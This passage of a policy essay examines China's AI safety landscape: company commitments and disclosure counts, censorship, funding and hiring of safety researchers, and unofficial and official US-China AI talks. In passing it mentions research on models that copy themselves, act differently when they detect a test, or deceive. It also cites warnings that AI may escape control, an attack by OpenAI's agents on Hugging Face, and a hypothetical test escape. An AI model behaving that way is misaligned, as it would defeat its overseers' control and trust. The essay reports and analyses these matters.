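A critic has a stronger case when a company has broken its own promise, and AI companies have made many. Besides the Seoul commitments of 2024, there are the Chinese commitments that CAICT's industry alliance published in December 2024, signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers describes their terms as close to those of Seoul.

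In July 2025 companies repeated the pledge under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was not among them, and DeepSeek has not publicly explained why. In February 2026 another 13 companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, again through CAICT's alliance.

The alliance can get companies to sign these promises, and it may well remind them of the promises in private. But no Chinese body appears to publish a record of which companies have kept them, and foreigners have done most of the public checking.

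Western companies break promises too, and campaigners and politicians have been among those checking on them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. The signatories could embarrass Google but had no way to make it agree with them, and it replied that it was keeping its commitments.

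The most detailed check on Chinese companies comes from the American firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review reported in October that the firm found a published safety result specific to the model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%. Nine of the 31 had a result available at or before launch, and the other 22 got one later. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 apparently came with some disclosure that the firm could not match to a test of that model.

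The count leaves out any private tests. It also gives a minor model from 2021, released before anyone had signed anything, the same weight as a flagship from 2026, so a company that improved sharply this year could still look bad. Because the count covers only Chinese developers, it can't show how far they trail American ones. Still, nine results by launch in almost six years is very few, and a customer who wanted to compare the risks of Chinese models before using them would usually have found no results to read.

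The critic also need not be a nonprofit. SemiAnalysis, which made the count, is a business, and the work required only public documents and patience. A Chinese university could have done it, but none seems to have. This suggests that the obstacle is not a lack of skill or data, though professors also have little to gain professionally from counting missing paperwork.

Disclosure has improved since. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's study.

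The timing only partly supports crediting the bad publicity. Z.AI had started before SemiAnalysis's figures reached the press. In mid-August, the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) credited Z.AI with two of the most significant frontier safety moves yet by a Chinese developer, and in September the company began the staged release of GLM-5.3. Officials had also announced plans for a law covering the whole life of AI systems, so companies that expected to soon need safety documents had reason to start writing them whatever a foreign research firm said. Thorbecke sees pressure from the debate abroad and, increasingly, from inside China.

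### Censorship and self-censorship

A guest author in AI Frontiers studied 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, including *AI 2027* and Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43% of the Chinese articles and posts mentioned it. The share was 60% for those about *AI 2027* and 18% for those about Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

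Some editors made small changes. A headhunting company's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers, published a timeline of *AI 2027* that left out the events involving China. Others cut whole passages, as the financial news service did with Amodei's paragraph on the Party.

The author thinks writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves. The original essays are freely accessible in China, and a few of the sources discussed the passages about China openly, which would be odd if the state had ordered their removal. Some editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. The cuts left in the warnings about AI. The articles on Amodei's essay probably had more than a million readers in total, as did those on *AI 2027*, and 85% of the sources described the ideas without taking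 a side.

Chinese censors let people say fairly freely that AI may escape human control, but give them much less freedom to say that the Party might misuse AI. Criticism of a Chinese company falls between the two, and critics have to guess how much the censors will allow.

The Cyberspace Administration decides which public AI services may launch and also polices what people write online, which makes it harder to guess what criticism is safe. According to Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26*, it sits under the Party's Propaganda Department. Someone who calls a registered chatbot dangerous may seem to be criticising the officials who approved it. In 2023 the administration also ran a campaign against online posts that damage companies' reputations. The campaign targeted falsehoods and extortion, but an honest critic can't be sure that a powerful company won't complain.

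Fangcun and Concordia published anyway. It may have helped that registration tests largely ignore weapons and loss of control, so a poor result on those risks does not contradict an official verdict. It may also have helped that they wrote about measurable behaviour and gave DeepSeek credit where its model had improved. A report arguing that DeepSeek should stop releasing its most capable models would be harder to present as a technical finding. It is unclear how much of the silence on company policy comes from fear, because nobody can count the reports that Chinese researchers decided not to write.

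### Private advice and regulatory orders

Defenders of the Chinese institutions can reply that private pressure works better than public criticism for those able to use it. A ministry can summon a company, and an official or a trusted professor can raise a problem before the company has to defend itself in public. The delay of Chinese chatbots in 2023 supports this view.

The official response to OpenClaw is a more recent and better documented case. It was fast, and the emergency team followed its general warning with separate advice for companies, developers and ordinary users.

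Chinese state agencies used newspapers, social media and a humorously titled manual, not just private advice, because they needed to reach everyone who had installed the agent. The published record covers what the agencies did in more detail than what cloud providers changed as a result. The case is evidence that officials can act quickly, but also that they have some use for publicity.

The police inspections are a more direct test of how well orders work. Companies already have to account for their training data when they register a service, yet most of those inspected had problems with that data, so the threat of penalties had evidently not made careful handling routine. The officers did have an advantage over nonprofits, because they could examine records that no nonprofit would have seen.

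The bureau may have chosen companies it already suspected, and some of the problems may have been trivial. Because it didn't name the companies, outsiders can't check whether they have since fixed the problems. If it had published the names, customers could have put pressure on the companies too, with almost no extra work for the police.

Private pressure also works only if an official wants to apply it. Regulators acted on leaked data and unlicensed chatbots because they cared about those problems, but they have not yet made similar demands about weapons or loss of control. A professor who raises such a danger privately might persuade an official. If not, publicity is one of the few means left, and a scholar who values access to the ministry has a strong reason not to use it.

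A Chinese group could criticise AI companies in public more safely by judging them against promises that the state has endorsed. It could report each year which of the 17 companies that made commitments through CAICT's alliance had published what they promised. It would not have to question the Party, call for a pause or use a foreign scorecard. A new nonprofit could do this, and so could Tsinghua or CAICT itself.

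## Training and paying safety researchers

Checking every year whether AI companies have kept their promises requires paid staff. A Chinese student who wants to do this work must first hear about catastrophic risk, then find a supervisor, have an income while training, and get hired. Chinese universities handle the early stages well, but researchers have difficulty getting a salary from anyone other than a university, the state or an AI company.

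### Hearing about the risk

Western students often encounter AI safety in a campus club before any professor teaches it. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, from ERA Fellowship, a British programme for research on AI risk, lists one fellow who led Princeton's AI alignment club and another who helped run MIT's. ERA also took Gökhan Önel, who had worked in analytics at Meta for 13 years, to study how to monitor AI systems after release. Someone that far into a career is unlikely to start a doctorate just to find out whether safety research suits him, but he can try it on a fellowship.

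Enthusiasts tried to build a similar community in China, but some Chinese participants thought it was a poor fit for the country. One argued in an online discussion in 2023 that five years of trying had produced no field. Most people on the Chinese forums were expatriates or lived abroad, and they posted in English and repeated Western ideas. Enthusiasts also promoted AI safety together with effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. According to this critic, many Chinese people think it naive to work for nothing or to choose a career in order to change the world. Colleagues who heard about AI risk still found it interesting, and said they might change jobs if a company working on it paid well.

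Others in the discussion replied that the critic had offered little evidence, and that some Western material, such as training in forecasting, could work in China if someone adapted it. Later developments are a stronger rebuttal. In 2023 the critic knew of only one Chinese group doing technical alignment work, funded by its founder, and expected that there would still be no field in five years. By mid-2026, Concordia AI counted 28 key research groups. Concordia defines safety research more broadly than the critic did, so comparing the two numbers doesn't give an exact measure of growth, but a field clearly exists.

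But the critic was largely right about the culture. The field grew through laboratories and conferences and took little of its style from the Western community. When Nathan Labenz attended a research presentation at Tsinghua in July 2026, the slides cited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that Western visitors had helped spread these ideas, mostly by talking to academics. Chinese students can now learn about loss of control from a professor or a speech by the president, without joining a club.

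### Finding a supervisor and a topic

Chinese university groups can train safety researchers well, but their best graduates can easily leave. Tianyi Alex Qiu was a member of Peking University's alignment team, and research he led won a best-paper award in 2025 at ACL, one of the main conferences on language technology. Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu* says he has also worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and holds an Anthropic fellowship in London. His is only one career, so it proves little about other graduates.

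The ACL prize is evidence against the common worry that publication targets and grant topics confine these groups to near-term problems, since a leading conference gave its top award to alignment research. Chinese researchers have also worked on other subjects that a nonprofit could easily have picked. Labenz lists papers on whether AI systems can copy themselves, on models that behave differently when they notice a test, and on deception. At an event in Shanghai he saw a talk on keeping dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model, so that a developer could switch those parts off or remove them. American researchers had just published something very similar.

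His general impression gives the worry more support. He found Chinese safety work less speculative than American work and more concerned with reliability and protecting minors. American professors with conventional careers seemed much the same to him, so the weakness seems to come more from universities than from China.

Company funding probably favours near-term work more strongly. On 18 November 2026 Alibaba and Huazhong University of Science and Technology agreed to set up a joint centre with "frontier safety" in its name. TMTPost's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心* reports that the centre's first nine projects cover attacks on large models and defences against them, the security of agents and devices, software security, and privacy. The work on agents may prove relevant to loss of control, but a company selling AI products needs help in all four areas today.

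Some state support leaves room for research on distant problems. The city of Beijing has a Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment (superalignment means controlling systems more capable than the people supervising them). According to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Researchers there can cite the laboratory's name to justify working on a distant problem. It is unclear how much state grant money goes to research on catastrophic risk, whether through this laboratory or through the national programmes that fund much of Chinese science.

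Academic incentives may do more damage to work that produces no new paper. A safety field needs people to run the same tests on every new release, check other groups' results, and write confidential reports on what information a model can provide about pathogens. None of this does much for a young academic's career. This may help explain why Concordia AI, which is outside the universities, runs the Chinese platform that repeats its tests regularly.

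Engineering departments also produce researchers with a narrow range of backgrounds. Labenz kept asking whether anyone in China was trying to base an AI's values on Confucian or other Chinese traditions, and found nobody. One professor told him that people of his generation were all engineers and none had really studied philosophy. In the West, small nonprofits gave philosophers a place in the field early on. A Chinese student with a philosophy background would have more trouble finding a supervisor.

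### The Tsinghua hub

The nearest Chinese counterpart to a Western fellowship centre is the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽), part of Tsinghua University's College of AI. Tsinghua announced in July 2026 that it had launched the hub with an international symposium. The hub's founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing. The hub plans to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing as residents.

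Its founders are consciously copying hubs in other countries. Speakers at the launch mentioned Constellation in Berkeley, LISA in London and a hub in Singapore. They counted about 16 such places worldwide and said they wanted theirs to be among the best. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the event, while one large Chinese technology company told him it had an AI agent reading the American safety debate every day.

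The hub could make a separate nonprofit fellowship unnecessary. MATS, probably the best-known Western programme, gives early-career researchers a mentor, a stipend and about three months to complete a project. Tsinghua has plenty of mentors and students, and its name would reassure parents and later employers more than a small charity's would. Whether the hub can replace such a fellowship depends largely on who pays for it, whether residents choose their own topics, and whether people without a university post can join. The plan to send students out and bring residents in suggests that the hub will mainly serve people who are already researchers, which would leave out a Chinese equivalent of Önel.

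Residents at Constellation also have independent employers nearby, since METR and Redwood Research are in the same city and both hire safety researchers. Residents at Tsinghua have hardly any, although they are close to other universities, several state institutes and some of China's best AI companies.

### Grants and donations

China has plenty of charitable money, and some of it goes to science. *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan, estimated that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. EconoTimes reports that companies gave 115.6 billion yuan of this (about 77%) and individuals gave 33.9 billion. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion).

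These figures include donated goods as well as cash, and they don't show how much, if any, went to AI safety. Still, a thousandth of the research total would be 14.6 million yuan, enough to pay a small team for a few years, so the obstacle is finding a willing donor. Labenz had the impression that Chinese donors prefer causes everyone already agrees on. Technology companies also have little reason to fund people who might criticise them.

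American donors have been much more willing to fund safety research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the American funder Coefficient Giving. The grant is worth about 250 million yuan, nearly 2% of the total *Giving China* counted for scientific research in a year.

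But much of the Western money comes from the industry that the researchers worry about. Stan writes that the next wave of funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. By late November one of them, Anthropic, had gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that some of the field's main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, as do the employees of the leading companies. He asks what would happen if those companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance of this at 10% or higher. Such a crash could end many safety jobs in Berkeley and London, but it would have much less effect on the salary of a professor at Tsinghua, who depends on the state.

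Foreign donors could in theory fill the gap in China. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* carried a notice that Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a China background. Those grantmakers may end up funding research about China done in other countries, since Chinese law makes direct grants cumbersome. The founder who was paying for his own alignment group in 2023 reportedly couldn't navigate the Western application process, even before any legal question arose.

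### Getting hired

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing institutes are natural first employers for someone who wants to work on safety without joining a company. Their publications show that they support real research groups, but not how many of the researchers have permanent posts. Some will be students who leave after a year or two.

Chinese companies offered few jobs in AI safety research until October 2026, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a safety department called Alignment & Preparedness. The department is part of Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit. The Paper, a Chinese newspaper that had seen an internal email, reported that no other frontier AI lab in China had a separate safety department.

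The department's work will include catastrophic risk. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), it will try to make agents safer and keep models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It will also write specifications for how models should behave, train models to follow them, and monitor risks. The email included a promise to cooperate with outside research institutions and third-party evaluators, which could mean contracts for groups like Concordia.

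AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed wants ten researchers for posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed says they will get computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. Few universities could match that offer, and academic safety groups often lack computing power. Seed's recruitment post describes safety as a "core capability" that will decide whether companies can deploy models at scale. This commercial argument may keep the department going longer than a moral one would.

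Ten people is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size, though still a lot for a Chinese developer if CMLKevin and Sun's estimate of the main developers' alignment staff is right. Seed had only just begun recruiting in October, so it is too early to know how much influence the department will have over releases.

Job titles are a poor guide to how many such posts exist. Two months earlier, ByteDance had reportedly created another top-level department with "safety" in its name. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that finds, generates, cleans and checks training data. It grew out of a data team from 2023, and its head is a former TikTok executive. Counting its staff as safety researchers would overstate the total.

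Some researchers would rather sell safety services than work for a developer, but they need customers, and most Chinese customers want help with current problems. In June 2026, the Longgang district of Shenzhen opened one centre that tests AI and robots for local companies and another that responds to security incidents. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang opens 2 hubs to secure AI, robotics Industry* (2026) describes the testing as a public service. Such centres create work for engineers who can find flaws in robots, but they may also take business from private testing firms. Local robot makers are unlikely to ask either a public centre or a private firm to test whether a language model could help someone build a weapon.

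### Are jobs the only thing missing?

Some observers think that Chinese universities already train enough able people and that China only needs to employ them. The colleagues in the 2023 discussion fit this view, since they were interested in AI risk and were waiting for funding. The growth in research groups also fits, since each group produces graduates every year. If ten posts at one company can make national news, there are probably more junior candidates than jobs. Nobody has published the number of applicants per post, which would show whether this is true.

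The claim looks weaker at senior level. ByteDance is recruiting globally and in California, perhaps because it wants the best people anywhere, or because few people in China have run a safety team at a frontier developer. Universities can't easily teach that experience. They also haven't trained many people in the skills a watchdog needs, such as reading company disclosures closely, investigating an incident, or explaining a technical danger to reluctant officials. In the West, people mostly learn these skills on the job, often at nonprofits, and some, like GovAI's alumni, then take them into companies and government.

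A new Chinese nonprofit would therefore add little to the training of technical researchers. It could add more by paying for a year of work on an unfashionable idea, or by giving a mid-career engineer a way into the field. Neither costs much, and Tsinghua's hub could do both. A university would find it harder to offer researchers somewhere independent to work later. An Anthropic employee who resigns over safety can look for work at METR or Redwood Research, and may speak more freely knowing that. A ByteDance researcher who did the same could try Concordia AI or Fangcun AI, but the other options would be another developer, a university or the state.

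## Unofficial talks with foreign experts

A professor who depends on the state for a salary is badly placed to criticize a Chinese company in public, but may be a good person to send to a meeting with Americans. Foreign experts want to know what Chinese officials think, and they want someone who can tell those officials what they said.

Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track I. Unlike Track II talks, Track 1.5 talks include officials, who attend in a private capacity.

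### What unofficial talks can do

An academic can suggest a limit on AI without committing anyone, while the other side may treat the same suggestion from an official as an offer. R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT and a former US official, has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security run by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), he said that experts can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap while both governments keep "total deniability". Experts also have more time than officials, who can't sit through 100 hours of dialogue or write a 50-page study of every question.

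Experts can also agree on what terms mean before the negotiators meet. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, Chinese and American officials can agree to discuss "AI safety" and arrive with different subjects in mind. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the only official AI talks of the Biden years "shambolic" and said that the two sides came with different expectations of the agenda.

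Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. After the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024, they held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. During that time, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025, and Brookings and Tsinghua continued their dialogue.

Participants pass the results to governments informally, by briefing officials they know or publishing a joint statement that officials may read. Governments can use some of the results or ignore them. This route is direct in China, where senior academics often advise the leadership, but it isn't reliable. Hass said that some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and that progress then comes in sudden steps.

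### The main channels

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists, mainly from China, the United States and Canada, and policy experts and some people from industry. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is a main convener, and FAR.AI, the Californian nonprofit, has supported the series. It is unclear how the two sides share the costs. The first meeting, held near Oxford in 2023, produced the open letter on uncontrolled AI development that prominent Chinese scientists signed.

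The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the conference, describes the resulting "Shanghai Consensus". The signatories warned that advanced AI may deceive people and escape their control. They called for safety assurances from developers, verifiable global limits on AI behaviour, and research on systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had described such risks as mostly in the future, but the Shanghai signatories noted that some existing systems could already undermine efforts to control them.

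The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, and the foreign signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's best-known AI scientists. A co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory also signed. The statement did not bind the signatories' employers or governments.

During the trip Hinton also met officials so senior that few nonprofits anywhere could have arranged the meetings. Before the conference he, Yao and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts don't specify which AI risks came up, but Hinton's public speeches that week were largely about losing control of AI.

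The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue deals more narrowly with national security. The Chinese host is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu leads. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, appeared with Edelman at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 2026. Several of the Americans have worked in government. Hass, for example, managed an earlier state visit by Xi Jinping to Washington. Edelman said the two sides meet out of "mutual interest", without trusting each other. Both sides fear that terrorists will use AI for biological attacks or hacking, and that a misunderstanding about AI could start a war. Neither Edelman nor Xiao said who pays for the dialogue.

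Concordia AI connects a wider range of people. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the official talks by the American nonprofit Asia Society, calls it the most active Track II connector between the Chinese and Western safety communities. Concordia hosted a public forum on AI safety and governance at both the 2025 and 2026 World AI Conferences.

In 2025 it also co-hosted a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres, including Fu's. Participants were allowed to use what they heard but not to reveal who had said it.

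### CnAISDA

China's network of AI safety institutions, CnAISDA, grew partly out of this kind of contact. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, foreign policy experts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed their government to create one.

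Several groups wanted the role. Singer and colleagues describe new institutes opening in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claiming to represent China's official institute. Officials avoided choosing a winner by linking existing institutions. The decision came too late for the international network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among the ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. CnAISDA debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

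DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the eight members on its original website:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

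CCID's place on the list is surprising because it has done little on AI safety. It is an institute under the industry ministry that coordinates trade associations, including one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was not on the list, although Zeng helped build the network.

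CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where Yao, Xue and Fu work. Fu isn't named on the website, but she presented the network in Paris and in a newspaper article.

In 2025 CnAISDA lacked staff and budget, unlike Britain's institute, which started with £50 million a year and has employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA doesn't test models, though several of its members do.

Its main job is to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. Even its name seems adapted for foreigners, since "safety" comes before "development" in the English version and after it in the Chinese one.

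The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris called for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, for early warning thresholds for AI that could threaten human existence, and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. It also proposed that safety institutes share their methods, with the United Nations as the central forum.

In July 2025 CnAISDA organised a three-hour session at the World AI Conference, the first of the conference's flagship sessions to focus on safety. Hinton and Bengio took part. The head of CAICT warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said that the member institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support. According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed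 it. The companies that updated their safety commitments at the session also promised to join international discussions of AI safety.

Foreign experts helped persuade China to create CnAISDA as a counterpart to their own institutes. It gives those institutes a useful point of contact in a system with many overlapping bodies. It can attend their meetings but can't do the kind of testing they do, and Sheehan doubts that the network has any power beyond that of its members.

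### Official talks since 2024

The one notable follow-up to the Geneva talks in 2024 came that November, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The channel lapsed when the American presidency changed. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to staffing, because diplomats and White House generalists had run the talks without the agencies that understand frontier models.

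Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but they took about four months to begin. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the first session had taken place during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

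The next day, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In the statements, both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

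Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

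Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither his account nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange went ahead. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

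The incident channel is unfinished too. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Experts had unofficially proposed something similar before the governments reached their agreement. The 2025 workshop in Shanghai was about crisis coordination. In May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian called for a way to communicate about AI incidents and warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar proposal two days later. The order of events suggests that the experts had some influence, but it doesn't prove it. Officials could also have taken the idea from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

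The experts may be more useful now that the channel needs rules. For example, someone has to decide whether a country should send an alert when a model escapes from a test but engineers regain control of it within an hour. Because an alert could reveal a weakness in a company's security, officials may be reluctant to discuss real cases, but academics can work through hypothetical ones.

They may also be needed again to keep the US and China talking. Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think such disputes could strain the improved relationship.

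### Which Chinese bodies can speak for the state

The Chinese experts whom foreigners know best cannot make promises for the government. Sheehan has identified the agencies that might be able to. The table combines his analysis with Asia Society's.

| Body | What it could best discuss | Its weakness in talks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Compulsory testing and technical standards | It looks mainly inward and has little experience with foreign officials |
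| NDRC | AI policy as a whole | It has no special expertise in model safety |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Where the science is heading | It has had little direct part in recent AI rules |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses and standards | Its main interest is industrial growth |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International agreements | It can't direct the other bodies and lacks technical staff |

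Sheehan considers the NDRC a logical choice to lead the Chinese delegation because China's leadership has asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries. He was also told that CnAISDA is under the NDRC. As Bessent's counterpart, Sheehan suggests Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic relations with the United States. Holding the first session as part of the trade talks fits that suggestion, though it may also have excluded the people who test models.

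The Cyberspace Administration has the most direct route to Xi because it serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, his chief of staff. A warning given to its officials could reach Xi quickly, but they rarely attend the meetings where foreign scientists give such warnings. Sheehan sees this problem throughout the system, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, and powerful people often lack the experience or the wish to do so.

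Asia Society reaches the related conclusion that Beijing has no evaluator of frontier risk with clear authority. The institutes that test models remain separate from the agencies that can restrict them. If the two governments start comparing methods for testing models before release, it isn't obvious which Chinese body should represent China. Asia Society hopes the talks will push Beijing to give a few CnAISDA members more authority.

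The United States has much the same gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main evaluator, can't block a model's release and tests models only when companies agree. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. Chinese experts would also have trouble finding an American with both technical knowledge and lasting authority.

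### How closeness to the state affects the talks

Official connections help Chinese experts get a message to their government. The foreign ministry depends heavily on outside specialists, including those at Xue's institute at Tsinghua, where Fu is honorary dean. Xue can therefore pass on what a foreign scientist says when advising the ministry. American nonprofits rarely have such regular access to their own government, and a new Chinese one would have even less.

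The effect on candour is harder to judge because the most useful conversations are private. Concordia summarised four Chinese contributions to the debate before the May summit: pieces by Xiao, Cai and another Tsinghua scholar, Sun Chenghao, and an essay from a foreign policy think tank. All four supported cooperation, some with fairly specific proposals. In Concordia's summaries, none criticised a Chinese developer or ministry. Cai insisted that China would not passively accept rules defined by the United States. Scholars writing publicly just before a summit have reason to be tactful, so this is weak evidence of what they would say in private.

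Foreigners also struggle to tell whose view they are hearing. When Fu introduced CnAISDA, she defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to detect. Many independent researchers agree. But the argument also suits China's leading developers, and Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, so a listener could take it as her own opinion or as an official position.

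This uncertainty can do damage. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess an AI system's safety without access to it. Evaluators everywhere say the same, but Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily take it as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. American motives look mixed as well. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former US officials' argument that official AI talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese scientist who reads that has good reason to say less at a meeting, regardless of who funds it.

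Some ambiguity about whether a speaker reflects official thinking is useful, however, because it lets the speaker test an idea that the government can later disown. Governments also send messages through private foreign visitors. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for joint work on AI rules in October 2026, at a meeting with John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board, and the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. A Chinese expert who was completely independent of the state would be more credible as a scientist but less informative about Beijing.

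### Whether the talks need Western nonprofits

Western nonprofits have been involved in all three channels, but any international meeting needs foreign participants, so their involvement alone doesn't show that Chinese institutions depend on them. Whether someone else could replace them matters more.

Western universities could do some of the work, as the Oxford groups did in Shanghai. Chinese hosts can attract famous foreigners to their own events, and CnAISDA's conference session had several. But a public session opened by officials is a poor place to draft a joint text or admit a mistake.

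Asia Society finds that US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's safety community, even when both attended the same conferences. During the two-year freeze, most of the American organizations that Chinese experts could talk to were therefore nonprofits and universities.

Foreign nonprofits and Chinese institutions depend on each other for these talks. A foreign nonprofit generally needs a Chinese partner to hold a meeting in Shanghai, and it would have little hope of seeing a Politburo member without the help of someone like Yao. Tsinghua and FAR.AI are partners in the talks, and neither could do the other's part.

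Chinese universities come closer to replacing nonprofits in unofficial talks than in public criticism. They have the senior scientists, the foreign contacts and the access to ministries. Yet the group most active in connecting Chinese and foreign experts is Concordia, which is neither a university nor a state body. Dialogue takes a lot of routine work, such as preparing agendas, translating papers and staying in touch between meetings. Professors have other jobs, and CnAISDA had no staff of its own to do this work. A second group like Concordia might add little, but if Concordia closed, Tsinghua would have to hire people to take over its work.

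## What climate, food safety, air pollution and epidemics in China show

Official connections help a Chinese professor pass a foreign scientist's message to a ministry. They may help less when the message is bad news about a Chinese company or another official. Most of the AI disasters people fear have not happened, so there is little direct evidence of how Chinese experts would handle one. Chinese experts have a longer but mixed record on climate change, tainted milk, air pollution and epidemics.

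### Climate change

China's climate scientists worked much as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan have since worked on AI. They held state posts, took part in international science and used their standing to reach the leadership. They succeeded, but it took most of two decades.

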